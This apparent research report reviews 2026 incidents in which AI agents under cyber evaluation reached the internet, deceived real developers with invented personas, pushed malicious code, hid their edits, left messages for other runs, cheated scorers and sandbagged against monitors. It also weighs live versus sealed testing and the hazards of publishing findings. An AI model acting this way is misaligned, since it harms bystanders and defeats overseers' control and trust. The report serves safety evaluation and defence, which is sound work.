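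Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to support its proposal and sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left public messages for agents in other runs, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, runs that the evaluators treated as separate had become connected through a service outside the sandbox.

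AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The institute had no monitor designed to watch the agents during the test, but has since built one. AISI found no real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. In several cases the outcome depended on a person being careful. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

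AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent, the challenge was hard, and errors in some of the instructions led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Impossible tasks also contributed to OpenAI's incident, but they only partly explain AISI's, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The agents also had access to the open internet, there was no dedicated monitor, and no instruction told them not to deceive people or misuse the connection. AISI had assumed that models with safety training did not need such an instruction.

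*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up published on 23 October (AISI, 2026), examined why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and gave the model a summary of its actions up to the attack. They then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would do harm. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express, these edits did not make the model attack less often.

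*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the accompanying technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. In its reasoning, it frequently decided on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. It never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real, which is why AISI describes its reasoning as motivated. In the original run, an agent similarly judged the code-hosting site GitHub to be "genuinely real" but then treated the developers on it as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

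Mythos 5 was an extreme case. In a parallel study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic replayed the run from a point before the attack. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

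One limitation of these replays is that they are reconstructions, so a model that calls its targets simulated is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had used the same excuse when its targets were real.

### The cases compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, at Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended isolation | No direct internet access; software through a package proxy | No internet access | Separation from AISI's own systems; open internet |
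| Actual isolation | Agents reached the internet through flaws in the proxy | Internet open by mistake | As intended |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents after a separate alert | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | AISI's security team, through general monitoring |
| Delay | Nine days from the break-in; eight weeks from the first forbidden internet access | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases; about seven for the fourth | Three days |
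| Harm | Stolen credentials, private data and code; control of servers at two companies | Break-ins at real organisations; data taken and deleted; malicious code run on 15 systems | None found; limited effects on outsiders |

No monitor stopped the agents in these cases before they had acted on outsiders. The two organisations that Anthropic reached about its first three incidents had not noticed anything. Those break-ins might have remained unknown without OpenAI's disclosure.

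Anthropic's first review found about one bad run in 23,500, while AISI had one in 12. These rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic searched a large collection of hacking tests and AISI's figure comes from one difficult challenge in which every agent had internet access. Even the lower rate is a problem for a large programme. Irregular usually has two or three days to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, so rare failures will happen from time to time and staff have little time to find them.

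### Would better sandboxing have been enough?

These events can be interpreted as ordinary security errors. Someone at Irregular failed to rule out a real website, and neither company checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI could have closed its connection or limited it to a list of sites, as it already did in its other evaluations.

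OpenAI made ordinary errors too. Many of its sandboxes shared one set of proxy credentials, which helped agents take over the proxy. Green criticises the company's security team for doing nothing about the message board in May and for rebuilding the server in July without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Agents used a similar public flaw when they took control of machines in OpenAI's research network on 19 July.

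The other interpretation is that capable agents will keep finding gaps, however careful the engineers are. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this view within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) predicts further incidents because AI abilities are advancing faster than the means of controlling them. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, endorses the finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a common type of sandbox, cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because the machine exposes too much code to attack. The finding comes from an experiment in which a hacking model, GPT 5.6-Cyber, succeeded so often that the tester called for a reassessment of sandboxes in general.

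The failures at Anthropic and AISI are weak evidence on this question because nothing blocked the agents from reaching the internet. No agent broke out of AISI's virtual machines, but agents that could already get online had little reason to try.

OpenAI's case is a better test because its agents faced a real restriction, and that restriction failed repeatedly. After the repairs in early July, the agents were online again within about a day of the tests restarting. They used a previously unknown flaw, so installing every available update would not have stopped them. OpenAI concludes that no single control is reliable and that it should expect models to find new flaws and attack the controls themselves.

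The July repairs were modest because they left the agents connected to the proxy. After the attack, OpenAI removed the proxy from this research environment, moved the work into microVMs and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. Removing the connection is a stronger measure than repairing it because security no longer depends on finding every flaw in the proxy's software.

Incidents continued after this overhaul. Green reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in late September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot, and that outside investigators were still finding new traces of agent activity on public websites. OpenAI had missed the route the agent used, despite spending two months on its defences and using its own models to search for weaknesses. Its checks in October found more routes. Supporters of better engineering could still argue that a true air gap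 would have closed the September route as well.

Each gap found in 2026 had a known kind of remedy, and the evidence suggests that better engineering would have prevented most of the harm. But evaluators cannot assume they will find every gap in a connected environment before the agents do. Irregular similarly thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind today but may not be enough for stronger models.

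Safer models would reduce the number of attempts. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models attacked outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions used in its public products. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Anthropic's newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Despite these improvements, a model that misbehaves in 30% of runs still needs an effective barrier.

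Some of the failures were in human oversight rather than in the sandbox or the model. OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating and getting past their restrictions in May and June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A stronger sandbox might have delayed the agents, but stopping the run on 27 June required only a decision by the people on call.

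## Do isolated tests still measure what matters?

Critics of isolated testing object that a model in a sealed test can't look up documentation, download tools, open accounts or talk to people online, as a real attacker can, so its score may be too low.

AI companies and security firms argued over this objection in August 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Technology companies had isolated their sandboxes for a generation to keep malicious software and unfinished apps from damaging anything outside, and the summer's break-ins gave them another reason. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, nevertheless suggested that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. He argued that evaluators have to bring a model "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario"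 to measure what it can do.

Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thought it was too late to keep models off the internet, because companies were already testing them there, "intentionally or not". Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, warned that there may be victims nobody knows about. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for real-time oversight in a statement for the agency and said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

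Charosky's point is a weak argument for live testing, since past exposure does not make the next run safer. Bernadett-Shapiro's warning counts against it, because evaluators can't weigh a harm they have not measured. Faster monitoring would help but has limits. OpenAI planned to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, but the malicious package that Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's tests was online for only about an hour and still ran on 15 systems.

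Lahav's argument depends on how much isolation distorts a test result, and in which direction. Missing tools lower a model's score and simplified targets raise it, while signs of an artificial environment can change a model's behaviour in either direction.

### Missing tools and information

A model can perform much worse when it cannot look things up. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of research on hacking agents, cites an old study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of serious, publicly known software flaws when it had the public description of each one, and 7% when it did not. An attacker with an internet connection could easily find those descriptions.

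The software around the model also affects test results, as the jump from 5% to 71% in Barnett and Thiergart's example showed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a recent example from outside hacking. On a set of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 98.6% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long task. When the model was set to reason only a little, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. AISI has likewise found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears.

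Evaluators can make up for most of these losses offline by copying the descriptions of known flaws into the sandbox, installing better tools and allowing longer runs. But a sealed test can't supply information that nobody thought to include, or a service that exists only online.

A live connection can also make a score less accurate, since an agent may use it to find the answer instead of solving the task. AISI reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked.

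### Signs that the surroundings are artificial

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes test results hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt AISI's July incident as a simulation and found that Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the attack, although earlier Anthropic models often did. They think the improvement may partly reflect the newer model's greater awareness that it might be in an alignment test, since models with that awareness generally do not attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for its results to be reliable.

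Awareness can also make behaviour worse. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them when it would have left real ones alone. AISI suspects this explains some of Astra's behaviour in a different simulation, described below. Evaluators can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because they don't know whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

Developers face the same problem in their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but lists evaluation awareness among the limits of that finding. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This shows that Astra can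 hide skills, but not that it does so unprompted.

Live internet access would not necessarily solve this. Mythos 5 had access to the real internet in July and still described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models claim to be in a simulation even during ordinary use.

### Simplified targets

A test environment is usually smaller and tidier than a real network, and often contains a flaw that the evaluator planted. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which every model scored near the maximum against a planted flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero against a genuine flaw in large, widely used software. One genuine flaw is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that success against planted flaws is a poor guide to whether a model can find real ones.

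Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 small, self-contained challenges at least once. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges built on real software and hardware, it succeeded in 63% of attempts at the easy level and 39% at the hard level, and solved none of the most difficult challenges. Part of the gap arises because the first result counts challenges solved at least once, which is easier than solving them reliably.

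An inflated score does less direct damage than a deflated one, because the developer responds with too much protection. But the extra protection may block legitimate security work, and repeated false alarms can lead people to ignore a true one.

### Substitutes for the live internet

Evaluators can replace parts of the internet with imitations, or use real systems whose owners agree to the test.

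Copied websites, such as OpenAI's "offline world", let an agent search and read much as it would online. But they leave out anything published after the copy was made, and an agent generally can't log in to a stored page or change it. Broken links and missing pages may also reveal that the site is a copy.

Cached packages let an agent install ordinary software. If staff fill the cache before the run and then disconnect it, the agent can't get out through it, but it also can't install a tool that nobody expected it to need. A proxy that fetches software on request avoids this problem, but it needs the kind of connection that OpenAI's agents exploited. Siddik recommends that evaluators list every tool, credential and exit route, and test those routes, before the run starts.

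Fake people and services let researchers study deception without deceiving anyone. Another AI model can play a website, a program or a software developer and reply to whatever the agent does. This preserves the back-and-forth of dealing with people, but the simulator makes mistakes that a capable agent notices. AISI reduced these mistakes by giving its simulator tools for exact calculations and letting it correct earlier errors. Astra still spotted some, and occasionally reported errors that AISI could not confirm.

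Decoy credentials are false passwords or keys that evaluators leave where an agent may find them. They show whether the agent will use access that nobody gave it, and an attempt to use one is easy to detect. They do not show what the agent could have done with a working password. If the agent leaves the decoy alone, the result is ambiguous because it may have recognised the trap, a point Barnett and Thiergart make about such traps in general.

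The most realistic test targets are systems whose owners consent to testing, because they contain accidental flaws. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search for configuration errors in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy used to test changes before they reach users. It found and fixed several real problems. In a larger exercise, government teams used AI to find more than 400 flaws in British public-sector software and then repaired them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

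These exercises are better evidence that models can find flaws than that they can complete an attack. A staging copy also lacks the users and daily traffic of the live system. Owners can consent only to tests on their own systems, so evaluators still need a boundary between those systems and everyone else's.

### Would a model attack strangers?

In September 2026, AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that the real target uses (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). Mythos 5 had attempted one against a stranger's project in July. AISI could not ethically test this behaviour on the internet, so it used fake people and services.

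An AI model wrote 100 scenarios. In each, the agent had a difficult hacking challenge, a list of the networks it was allowed to attack and an internet connection that someone seemed to have left on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and suggested next steps that did not mention a supply-chain attack. Researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the result of every command, so nothing the agent did could affect a real system.

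According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra delivered malicious code in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a false account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early tests and added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

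The simulation also exposed a fault in a common piece of test software. In 82% of runs in these ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a particular action. The software always replied with the same automatic message, which told the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. AISI uses this software in its own evaluations, so the fault could have mattered in a live test.

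OpenAI's own simulation produced the opposite result. On more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used tasks from everyday work, while AISI used hacking challenges in which legitimate approaches had already failed. Both results can be right, because a model can behave better in general but worse under that kind of pressure. Both tests were simulations, so the difference shows that the choice of scenario can greatly affect a result even when the level of isolation stays the same.

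AISI's study can't show how often Astra would attack real people, because the researchers had aimed the scenarios at this behaviour, the usual safeguards were off, and Astra often questioned whether its environment was real. The study also can't show whether the attacks would have worked, since the simulator determined how the software and its maintainers responded.

Simulations based on past incidents are good at measuring known kinds of failure, but AISI regards finding new kinds as an unsolved problem. It knew to look for supply-chain attacks because models had already attempted them on the internet. This limit supports part of the case for live testing.

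### Can a sealed test reveal new abilities?

Zero Energy, the cyber range that AISI reported on in December, measured what models can do rather than what they are inclined to do. AISI switched off the internet in every run. If isolation generally hid dangerous skills, it should have hidden them in a test like this.

Help Net Security describes a simulated company with separate systems for office work, administration and research. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines. The models had to recover the stored password data of the research network's main administrator, without instructions from AISI on how to reach it.

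The two Astra models together completed 23 runs and succeeded in all of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older Astra model's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The models solved it without looking anything up online. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. In this case the sealed test revealed more ability than its designers had expected.

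The range was unrealistic in other ways besides the configuration error that gave the models a head start and the absence of a security team. Its network had no real users or cloud services, and its software lacked recent security updates. AISI had also made the target easier to attack by switching off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well inside the range's layered virtual machines.

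AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This is true of the models' skills, since better tools, a larger budget or human help might improve the results. However, the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which may have defenders watching. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC doesn't consider the test evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But the agency thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

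Fixing these gaps does not require a live internet connection. Mathur reports that AISI plans to correct the starting position in its next version and run the test from both outside and inside the network. AISI could also add human or automated defenders to the simulation.

### When is live access worth the risk?

An evaluator choosing between a sealed test and a live one has to weigh the risk of missing a dangerous ability against the risk of harming a bystander. Let *p* be the chance that a sealed test misses a dangerous ability that a live test would find, and *L* the harm from releasing the model without enough protection. Let *q* be the chance that the live test harms someone outside it, and *H* the severity of that harm. Based on expected harm alone, live access is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is greater than *q* × *H*.

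Nobody has reliable estimates of all four quantities, but there is evidence about what affects them. The value of *q* rises quickly with the number of runs. In AISI's July test, agents took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, if runs are independent, the chance of at least one such action in 20 runs would be about 82%. Even at 1 in 10,000, the upper limit Irregular gives for incidents in its advanced simulations, the chance of at least one in 5,000 runs would be about 39%. Many of these actions would do little harm, but the evaluator can't choose which ones occur.

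A missed ability could do far more harm than a single test incident, because a released model reaches many users, and anyone they attacked would be a bystander too. This is the strongest point in Lahav's favour. But developers can reduce that harm without testing online if they treat a sealed test's result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities and protect the model as if it were somewhat more capable.

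A live test is also useful only if its result could change a decision. When a sealed test already shows a dangerous ability, the developer needs strong safeguards whatever a live test would show. In September, OpenAI had classed Astra's cyber capability as Critical, a level at which the company's rules require safeguards even for internal use. A live version of Zero Energy would have put outsiders at risk to support a conclusion OpenAI had already reached.

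This is the reasoning behind staged testing, such as Callegari's sequence. Evaluators start with a simulation and stop if it settles the question. If the model fails and the simulation may be the reason, they improve its tools or move to a target whose owner consents. They open a live connection only if a question remains, such as whether an agent can work with an online service that nobody can copy, and they keep the connection under limits like those Callegari proposes.

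Earlier stages also help estimate how dangerous later ones may be. A model that attacks strangers in 29.2% of simulated runs is a poor candidate for live access, even if researchers can't tell how far that figure applies outside the simulation.

Building realistic simulations takes time that evaluators may not have. Irregular usually gets two or three days before a release, while Zero Energy took months to build. Evaluators would need to have simulations ready well before the models that require them arrive. Otherwise, those facing a deadline could end up using the live internet because it is already there.

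Some questions should remain off limits to live testing. To learn whether a model will deceive or attack people who have not agreed to take part, an evaluator would have to let it try, and if the model did so, the test would have caused the harm it was meant to prevent.

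## When does publishing a finding do more harm than good?

Publishing the results of a safe test can still create an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists the ways true information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it, but leaves open how common these hazards are and how they compare with the benefits.

Three of Nick Bostrom's categories of information hazard are especially relevant to AI safety research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a skilled reader may be able to act on without further details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out a potent idea that is already public, which saves an attacker the work of searching for it.

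A full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards is a data hazard. A report that a new kind of attack works is an idea hazard, even if it omits the method. A review that ranks known attacks by how well they work is an attention hazard, even though every attack in it is already public.

Leaving the details out of a paper therefore removes only part of the risk. Concealment can also attract interest, because people infer that a secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

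### Who gains more from the knowledge?

Most hazardous findings help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side gains more.

How much publishing a finding helps attackers depends on whether they would otherwise discover it themselves or hear it from one another, and on whether they can use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. A leading state cyber agency may already know it, and a complete novice may not understand it.

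Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers deciding whether to publish a result to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They exclude the argument, often made by researchers, that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it, since every group could use this argument to justify publishing. Their advice is sound for a professional body or a funder, but a researcher who can't influence other groups still has to accept that secrecy may achieve little.

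Publishing a finding helps defenders only if a fix is possible, someone has the resources to make it, and it reaches the people at risk. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A company can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates install it on users' machines.

In some other fields, the harm from publishing a finding is harder to prevent. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Some viruses have no vaccine. A centrifuge design helps a country make nuclear weapons without helping anyone protect themselves against them.

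Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is less likely to improve security than disclosing software flaws is. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion fits some of today's research better than the rest. Hacking evaluations mostly concern software, which its makers can often repair, while biological evaluations are closer to the cases in which defenders have no quick fix. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider only security, so they leave out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and the public's ability to hold laboratories to account.

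### A worked example

A small model combines the main factors. Suppose that attackers would rediscover a finding in *T* months if nobody published it. Publishing now lets them use it for those *T* months and causes *a* units of harm in each. Defenders need *f* months to produce and install a fix, and then gain *d* units of benefit a month. Compared with staying silent until rediscovery, publishing now is worth:

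*d* × (*T* − *f*) − *a* × *T*

If *f* is greater than *T*, the fix arrives too late to count, so the first term is zero. The numbers below are illustrative and use *a* = 4 and *d* = 10 throughout.

| Case | *T* (months) | *f* (months) | Value of publishing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rediscovery, quick fix | 12 | 3 | +42 |
| Slow rediscovery, slow fix | 12 | 9 | −18 |
| Slow rediscovery, no fix in time | 12 | More than 12 | −48 |
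| Rediscovery in seven months, quick fix | 7 | 3 | +12 |
| Rediscovery in four months, quick fix | 4 | 3 | −6 |

If others would rediscover a finding in 12 months, publishing it now does as much good as harm when the fix takes 7.2 months. If the monthly harm is as large as the monthly benefit, publishing now never does more good than harm, however fast the defenders work. When rediscovery is close, the total harm and benefit are both small, because publication changes what people know for only a short time.

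Nobody can observe *T* in advance. For hacking ability in general, a rough guide is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, which is four to seven months. AISI had measured this lag at six to ten months through most of 2025. A particular attack method may spread faster or more slowly.

The model compares publishing now only with staying silent, but researchers can also tell the developer privately and publish once the fix is ready. In the first case in the table, this would avoid three months of attacks and raise the value from 42 to 54. The model also leaves out everything after rediscovery. Defenders who start early would be better prepared by then, which favours publishing.

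Other simplifications affect the numbers. The model keeps counting attacks at the full rate after the fix, so *d* has to include the attacks that the fix prevents. It also treats all attackers alike, although some would rediscover the finding long before others. An average monthly harm describes the risk from a pathogen poorly, because most months might pass without incident and one might bring a catastrophe.

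### Scores, questions, methods, recipes and weights

Researchers can usually publish part of a finding, such as a score without the test questions or a description of an attack without the code. Different parts help different people. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a new insight matters most to skilled groups that had not thought of it. Code matters more to less skilled users, because experts can often rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model.

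| Item | What an attacker gains | What defenders can do after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Knowledge of what is possible and which model can do it | Restrict access to the model and repair likely targets |
| Test questions | Hazardous facts, if the questions or answers contain them | Write new questions, though the facts stay public |
| Attack method | A way to repeat the attack | Repair the flaw, if a repair exists |
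| Training recipe | A way to build a similar model or remove a safeguard | Control access to any rare data it needs |
| Weights | A working model that the developer can no longer control | Prepare for its use, since nobody can recall the copies |

The case for publication is usually strongest for test scores. A score contains no instructions, and it may be the only warning that owners of vulnerable systems get. It still carries an idea hazard, and the risk grows if the report names the tools or settings that produced the result.

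Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because later models may be trained on the questions and reproduce the answers. Their scores are then hard to interpret, so evaluators have a reason to withhold even harmless questions.

Publishing a model's weights carries the most lasting risk, because anyone with a copy can train the model further. Developers of open biological models have tried to limit this risk by removing hazardous data before training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard on models of five sizes. Removing data about viral proteins made the models worse at predicting the properties of those proteins but left performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models.

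Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues estimated the computing cost at about $80, even for the largest model. Their tests measured predictions about proteins and did not show that anyone could make a weapon. Because retraining required the removed data, the safeguard may last longer where that data is hard to obtain.

### Attacks on a model's safeguards

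Robustness researchers have good reasons to publish their attacks. A developer may not accept that a weakness is serious until someone demonstrates it. Publishing the details, rather than sending them only to the affected company, also lets other developers test their own products for the same flaw and lets researchers check whether a repair works.

Publishing an attack also gives it to people who want to use it, and some weaknesses have no known fix. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards on many different requests. The technique stays useful to attackers longer than a single jailbreak, because blocking one input does not necessarily stop the technique from producing another.

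How quickly a repair spreads depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts its own model can protect all of its users at once by updating one service. It can't do this for weights that people have already downloaded, since each user decides whether to install an update. An attack that is safe to publish after the hosted version is repaired may therefore still endanger users of an open version.

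Publishing a defence can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, so that they and others could study how to detect it. When the researchers ran Grover's articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason against making such detectors freely available. The same reasoning applies to the monitors that watch agents during tests, because anyone with a copy of a monitor can practise getting past it.

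The argument that attackers would find a weakness anyway is strongest for simple tricks, which many people try every day. It is weaker for methods that took a specialist team months to develop. Delaying publication of those methods gives defenders more time, if somebody is working on a fix.

### Early attempts at restraint

AI researchers argued about publication well before models could attack computer networks on their own. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that it would keep its research private by default. The update also described a new programme meant to reduce confusion about basic questions in the field. MIRI confirmed in *2018 in Review* (2019) that the policy covered its research overall.

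By 2024 MIRI was turning towards policy and public outreach. One reader who welcomed *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff recruited for technical work could adapt. The shift is little evidence of whether MIRI's secrecy was wise. Outsiders could not judge whether the unpublished work was dangerous, or whether their criticism would have improved it. They face the same difficulty with any organisation that keeps its findings private by default.

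In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. The company planned to release the model in stages, which it called an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

Two master's students at Brown University soon replicated GPT-2 and published their version. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which they thought made partial publication futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw, while OpenAI waited several months.

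Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a similar model in full, he accepted that it posed risks but argued that these risks made openness more important, because researchers needed the model to develop defences.

The replication showed that capable students could rebuild the model within months. The delay still held back people with less skill or computing power, until the students released their copy. The comparison with software flaws was poor from the start, because a software company can use the delay to write a patch, but no patch existed for readers' tendency to believe fluent text.

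Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of neural networks, partly to find out whether a model is safe, but their findings may also help companies build more powerful models. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) found no general answer to the question in their title, *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* They think the decision depends mainly on how much a piece of work helps make models safe compared with how much it helps make them more capable.

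Readers disagreed in their replies. Supporters of publication pointed out that few people work on interpretability and many work on capabilities, so publishing speeds up interpretability much more. One quoted an argument that interpretability tools, like other software, improve when thousands of people use and correct them. On this view, speeding up AI progress by six months would be worth it if everyone could then look inside their models.

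Opponents replied that current interpretability work seems harmless only because it doesn't yet explain much. A tool that revealed exactly how a network played Go would help people control such networks and also build better ones. One opponent described this as "it's all one tech tree". Some readers preferred to share results within a trusted group.

Some evidence supports the opponents' premise. *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, reports that sustained study of attention, a central mechanism in language models, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", and presents this as a point in the field's favour. This does not settle whether to publish such findings, because the same understanding may have helped safety researchers just as much. If the findings that most improve models also help safety researchers most, withholding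 the ones that seem most dangerous to share would slow safety research the most.

### Can coding agents rebuild what researchers withhold?

The Brown students needed skill and time to replicate GPT-2. AI agents may now be able to do similar work for anyone who can pay for a few hours of computing. In October 2026 AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited descriptions.

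They chose three tools. The simplest was a commercial product for designing molecules, whose makers had published a paper but not its code or weights. ProteinMPNN proposes a protein sequence to fit a given structure. RFdiffusion3, the most complex, generates new protein structures. The code and weights of both protein tools are public.

Four agents attempted each tool: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each worked in a sandbox without internet access and had 12 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers supplied training data and either the original paper's abstract or its full text. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full text, for a total of 72 attempts.

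A separate program then tested one function of each rebuilt tool and compared its score with the original's. The table gives the range of the four agents' average scores, where 100% equals the original's score.

| Tool | From the abstract | From the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed molecular design tool | 100.5–101.6% | 99.2–100.7% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 67.9–101.0% | 76.7–109.5% | $19.22 |
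| RFdiffusion3 | No clear reproduction | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because the agents optimized for the measure being scored. For the molecular tool, that measure was the share of designs that were chemically valid, which is only a minimum requirement for a useful molecule.

On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original, but it had cheated by returning known protein structures from a lookup table. Opus 5 reached about 60% in its two best attempts, but its designs almost entirely lacked a common structural feature of proteins. The task may also have been impossible in the time allowed, since the tool's own published training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours.

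The agents might have remembered the tools from their training. An automated reader found signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts, and 17 of those involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest of the three tools. It found such signs in only 3 of the 24 attempts on the closed tool, so recall is a less likely explanation for that result, which matters most here.

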